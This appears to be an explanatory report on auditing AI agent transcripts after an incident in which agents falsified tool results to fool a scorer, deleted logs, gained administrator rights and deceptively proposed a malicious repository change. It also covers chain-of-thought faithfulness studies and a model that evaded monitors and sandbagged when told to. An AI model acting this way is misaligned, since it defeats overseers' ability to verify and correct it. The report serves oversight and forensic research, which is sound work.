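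A message on the board was often hard to understand without knowing what its author was doing. Wijk and colleagues used two methods to connect messages with transcripts. The more thorough one started from the message and found the exact tool call for 93 of 100 random messages. The analysis agent looked for clues such as the author's name and the message's content, and tried other approaches if the first search failed.

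To analyse the whole board, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts one context window (the text an agent could see at once) at a time. In each window, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important messages the agent read and acted on. The model also summarised each message, and the team matched writers to readers using distinctive identifiers in the text.

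The result shows who influenced whom, which the board alone does not. For example, nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with one coordinating agent. With a sample of 30, the true share could be between about 15% and 49%, but even 15% would be a lot of influence for one agent. The method is less suitable for counting messages. It produced about 110,000 apparent messages, well above the roughly 70,000 in the team's main count, probably because it included many that agents tried and failed to post.

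#### Twelve sweeps

Wijk and colleagues ran twelve classifier sweeps over every context window to look for particular kinds of behaviour. One looked for participation in the attack and produced the estimate of about 700 agents. Others looked for agents that helped their peers, deceived people or tampered with transcripts. For each relevant entry, the model wrote an explanation and rated how important or interesting the entry was on a scale from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, searched the surrounding transcript, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers also read selected passages themselves.

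The random selection is a useful safeguard because the model that rated the entries could have misunderstood them, but it does not replace a labelled validation set. The methods appendix gives no sensitivity or specificity for any sweep, so readers can't apply the correction formula to the results.

One sweep found clear evidence of altered tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The researchers know it missed some, including a case involving the agent that founded the board, and they expect the true number to be somewhat higher. If all 96 are real and the sweep caught 80% of cases, the true number would be 120. If it caught 50%, which is conceivable because the behaviour was often complex and hidden in background processes, the true number would be 192.

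An earlier, broader sweep for deception had missed this tampering. The researchers found it only when they followed up other results from that sweep, and then wrote a separate rubric for it. A general question about deception was evidently not enough for the model to detect a specific technical trick. The team had little time to use the results of three of the twelve sweeps.

#### What the analysis agents got wrong

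Some of the errors were basic. While preparing a figure, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. Transluce warns in its advice for Docent that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when there is none. It recommends having the model rate each transcript separately and letting a person compare the results. An open-ended search for "interesting phenomena" also produced many claims that checking did not support, along with some real conflicts between agents.

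GPT-5.6 Sol also had a subtler problem: it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent never clearly described this as malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. Its reasons were that the other agents on the board had approved the change and that, as far as the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have too.

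This kind of error is harder to handle than a missed case, because a person who reads a mild summary has no reason to open the transcript, and asking the same model again may repeat the mistake. Wijk and colleagues worry that their anecdotes could present the agents' motives too charitably and exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

The researchers also couldn't rule out deliberate deception. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own behaviour. They found no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. A second model from another developer would have been a good check, but they presumably couldn't have sent OpenAI's unredacted transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided that problem.

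#### Why METR relied on them anyway

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they say that investigating this incident in six days would have been completely infeasible without AI help, and they accept having less confidence in the result than they would for a smaller incident that people could review by hand.

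That is a fair trade, but it affects some findings more than others. If a researcher read the passage behind a claim that an agent did something, the analysis agent only had to find that passage. Claims about how often something happened depend on the classifier's error rates, which nobody measured. Claims that something hardly ever happened are weaker still. For example, the finding that very few agents considered alerting a human relies on a sweep that people could check for false alarms but mostly could not check for missed cases.

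### Hugging Face's analysis agents

Hugging Face used the same approach for a narrower job. Its detection system already used language models to sort security alerts. After the intrusion, the company ran analysis agents over the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved, and separate real effects from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days.

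Most of these questions are easier to check than METR's. If an analysis agent reports that the attackers used a certain password, Hugging Face can look for the log-in in its own records, but no comparable record exists of an agent's motives. Hugging Face did not say how often its analysis agents were wrong, so the speed of their analysis is better established than its accuracy.

Hugging Face did this work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, because the safeguards of the commercial models it tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GLM-5.2 performed much worse at attacks in AISI's range than the leading models, but Hugging Face evidently found it good enough to analyse one. The company advises other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Wijk and colleagues met the same obstacle at OpenAI, which gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber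 safeguards, but most evaluators can't count on a developer to do that.

Refusals can also distort a count. If a model refuses to classify a transcript, Scout records a "refusal" error, and the analyst can complete the scan without that transcript. The refused transcripts are likely to be the ones with the most attack commands. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 transcripts and flags 38 of the remaining 950, or 4%. If 30 of the refused transcripts would also have been flagged, the correct share is 68 of 1,000, or 6.8%. An analyst can avoid this error by sending the refused transcripts to a different model or by reading them.

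## How far can the record be believed?

Even a perfect classifier can only find what the transcripts contain. Part of a run may be missing, somebody may have changed an entry, or the agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. Each problem needs its own check, because a transcript can contain every tool call and still show a false result for one of them, and an agent can give a misleading reason in a log nobody has changed.

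### Is the record complete?

Readers can rarely tell from a transcript alone how much of it is missing, so they need a second record of the same events. Wijk and colleagues had one because the agents' message board was on a server, separate from the transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact tool call. They conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it.

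The second figure is lower because most of the transcripts have gaps. Three of the sampled messages appeared between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours after their author's transcript ended, which suggests that some transcripts stop before the agent did. One agent sent another two of the sampled messages during a period that a container reset later erased from its transcript. The reset returned the agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and the agent wrote in its reasoning about seeing messages it did not remember sending.

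With a sample of 100, the true share of messages with a traceable tool call could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate method gave a similar result, with resets causing the loss of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The initial estimate from that method was 7.5%, but the researchers lowered it for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers can't check the adjustment.

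The check was most valuable when it showed that a set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI repeated it on the first set of about 285 transcripts, using roughly 300 messages about the attack, and could trace only 25% of the messages. It estimated the true share at about 30%, so anyone who had studied only those transcripts would have missed most of the attack.

Even a good result leaves some losses undetected:

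- The sample contains only messages, so it says little about work that agents never mentioned on the board.
- Agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, but agents exchanged some files through outside services.
- A message that an agent deleted from the board could not enter the sample. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator rights on a cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered.

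Evaluators can run the same check in a cyber range by comparing the transcript with process-creation records. Suppose the transcript contains 450 commands that started a program, the machine's log contains 400, and 360 appear in both. The transcript then has 360 of the 400 commands the machine logged, or 90%, and the machine's log has 360 of the 450 in the transcript, or 80%. If the gaps in the two records are unrelated, the total number of commands is about:

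450 × 400 / 360 = 500

The two records contain 490 different commands between them, so about 10 are in neither. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method underestimates the total if one cause removes the same commands from both records, such as a reset that wipes both the machine and the transcript. An agent that deliberately hides a command will probably try to keep it out of both records.

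### Has anyone altered it?

At least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls that misstate what happened on the machine. These agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject solutions they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

All the cases of falsification the researchers found were small tests and easy to notice. In one, a command that should have taken some time finished at once and returned the wrong text. The researchers also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve something, and found neither. They acknowledge that better concealment might leave nothing to find, but argue that agents would probably have passed through an intermediate stage, which the transcripts should show. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the agents shared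 their methods on the board, and an agent that arrived late could have skipped the clumsy early attempts.

The transcript showed the agents' preparations for the falsification and all the output they received. It therefore correctly recorded what the model had read, even where it was wrong about what the machine had done. Researchers can still use such a transcript to study an agent's decisions, but not to establish the effects of its commands.

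Some agents also edited or deleted logs on their own machines, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent alter the stored transcripts through 13 July, the end of their study period, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date.

OpenAI, however, claims that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. If those logs match the transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues, the claim is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts. OpenAI may mean that no entry changed after it was stored. Both accounts could then be true, because some entries would already have been false when they were stored.

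#### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent with administrator rights on a machine can change the logs stored there or stop the program that writes them. Evaluators can limit the damage by having the machine send each record to another computer immediately, so that an agent that gains control can affect only later records. If the machine also sends a signal every minute, evaluators can tell from a missing signal that something has stopped, but not why.

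The record is safer if it is made somewhere the agent never controls, such as a network sensor or the software that runs the virtual machines. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, a separate host decides whether to allow each tool call and logs the decision. The agent's own software holds no keys.

The receiving computer can keep the records in append-only storage, which lets users add entries but not change or delete them. This protects the records from an agent with an ordinary account, but may not protect them from one that becomes an administrator of the storage system, as agents did with Artifactory.

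#### Chained hashes

Evaluators can also make tampering detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and a hash chain includes each entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next one. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash of entry *i* is:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the content of the entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. A toy version of the chain starts with a hash of 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's value, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

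| Entry | Value | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 40 | 76 | 77 |
| 3 | 5 | 52 | 59 |
| 4 | 31 | 7 | 56 |

If somebody changes entry 2 but leaves the stored hashes alone, a checker that recalculates the chain gets 77 where the log has 76. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the sequence numbers. But a person or agent that controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash. The new chain is consistent and ends in 56, so only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 7, can detect the change. In the toy version, a forger could easily find other values that produce a final hash of 7, but nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

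The saved copy is called an anchor, and it must be stored where the forger can't change it. It protects only the entries before it, so if evaluators save an anchor every ten minutes, whoever controls the log can still rewrite or delete the entries added since the last one.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) propose anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single organisation controls. Evaluators who distrust only the agent do not need this, since they can keep a copy of the hash on an unconnected computer. A blockchain makes more sense when outsiders have reason to doubt the evaluator because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out, an append-only log that an organisation runs itself still requires others to trust that organisation.

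Outsiders had to trust OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign that this was untrue. If OpenAI had deposited hashes with an outside body during the runs, the researchers could have confirmed that the transcripts matched what the system originally stored. Hashes made after the incident would not have allowed this check.

Evaluators can erase passwords and personal data from a hash-chained log and still verify the chain if each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. *aiAuthZ* uses this design.

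#### What a hash can't prove

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since they were anchored, but not that the entries were true when the system wrote them or that it logged everything that happened. A falsified tool result would enter the chain like any other and pass every later check.

The agents' message board illustrates the same limit. By the end of 13 July, 19 identities on the board had posted public keys, which let other agents check who had signed a message. Wijk and colleagues list 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that the holder of a particular key had written the message and that nobody had changed it since, but the message could still be mistaken.

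An analyst can find an entry that was false from the start only by comparing it with a record from another source. If the transcript shows that an agent listed a directory at 14:03, but a process record outside the agent's control shows a different program starting at that moment, at least one of the records is wrong.

Comparing records works only if their sources are independent. Inspect's tool event and sandbox event may agree perfectly, but both contain output from the same machine. A contradiction between records is also much better evidence of a problem than a missing record. If a host log normally misses 10% of commands, about 50 of 500 commands will have no matching process record even when nothing is wrong.

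### Does the written reasoning reflect what drove the action?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer or action. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a complete account of the model's internal process to compare with the text. Most experiments therefore add an influence that the researchers control and check whether the model mentions it.

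#### An experiment from 2025

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They asked each question once as normal and once with a cue that pointed to a particular answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor preferred option D. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. A second model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's effect. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

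They tested three reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, and several models without this training. The table shows how often each acknowledged five of the seven types of cue.

| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square beside an answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
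| Long argument for an answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for the equivalent DeepSeek model without the training. But even the best result left about a third of the cases unexplained, and no model reliably reported that it had changed its answer because a user expressed doubt. Scaffolds also send agents stock messages partway through a run, so an agent might change course after one without mentioning it.

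The percentages slightly understate faithfulness because some answers would have changed without the cue. The models changed 1–5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, and cues typically changed 10–30%. If 20% of answers switch and 3% would have switched anyway, the cue had no influence in 15% of the switched cases, and a perfectly faithful model would score only 85%. Chua and Evans also caution that their questions were artificial and that their study tested only one aspect of faithfulness.

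#### Evidence from 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. He gave each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In these cases, the models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

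The measurement also depends on the classifier. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An evaluator who sees only a model's final answer also misses most of the evidence. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning.

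Dhoot (2026) tested whether a model can hide the influence of a hint it has to work out. The simple hints gave the answer directly, and the complex ones required a calculation. Across 11 models, silent use of simple hints exceeded the rate expected without a hint by 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they worked through it openly. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether silent use fell because models couldn't solve the complex hints silently or because they just didn't use them.

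#### The case for using it

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) supports using a model's written reasoning as evidence when the task is complex. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, together with clues to the answers. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. An agent in a cyber range has to plan over hundreds of steps, which is closer to working out a complex clue than to copying a simple one.

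METR used a looser standard of faithfulness than Chua and Evans. A model passed if it wrote out the main steps, even if it left out that they came from a clue. That standard suits an evaluator who only wants to detect a plan. METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases, with a specificity of 96.2%. Even with these good results, most flags would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare.

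*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't call reasoning unfaithful merely because it doesn't mention a hint. A model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account, so we should expect some omissions even without deception.

The Hugging Face transcripts are further evidence that an agent's reasoning can reveal its intentions. Agents wrote openly about faking evidence for the scorer, and OpenAI describes its models as "highly explicit" about their attempts at deception. A search for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none. But open plans are much easier to find than hidden ones, so these examples can't show how often agents concealed their intentions.

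#### The case against relying on it

The 2025 results may not hold for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that the control score rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors.

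These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. They show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, but are much weaker evidence of what it does in an ordinary run. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, an evaluator should give less weight to the absence of suspicious passages in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's.

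Training could make the problem worse. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of answers as a reward model does during training, and it preferred the unfaithful ones. Dhoot also warns that models might stop writing down their use of hints if developers trained them against monitors.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues translate a model's internal activity into words as the model generates each token, then train a classifier to recognise signs of unfaithful reasoning (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, 2026). The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators could use it only on open-weight models unless a developer gave them special access.

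#### What other records can check

Host and network records can confirm or contradict much of what an agent writes about its actions, provided the agent couldn't alter them.

| What the agent writes | Record that can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I have already scanned this subnet." | Process and connection records | Whether it remembers the result |
| "I'll read the file without changing it." | File records | Whether it considered changing it |
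| "I found the password in the configuration file." | File and log-in records | Whether it already had the password from elsewhere |
| "I'm working offline." | Connection records at the gateway | Whether it knew that a tool used the internet |
| "I'll stop, because this is out of scope." | All later activity | Why it stopped |
| "I think this server is part of the exercise." | The range's layout, for the fact | Whether it really believed this |

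An agent's false statement about its actions may be a lie or a mistake. If an agent writes that it is working offline while a program it installed checks for updates, the gateway record contradicts the agent but doesn't show that it meant to deceive anyone. A mistake would be less likely if an earlier tool result had shown the agent the connection.

An agent's statements about what it believed are the hardest to check. An agent might attack a server outside the range and write that it thought the server was a permitted target. Connection records can confirm the attack, and the model's input can show whether the agent had received the list of permitted targets, but neither shows how the agent understood the list. An experiment can help. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 clear evidence that its target was a real person, and it continued anyway.
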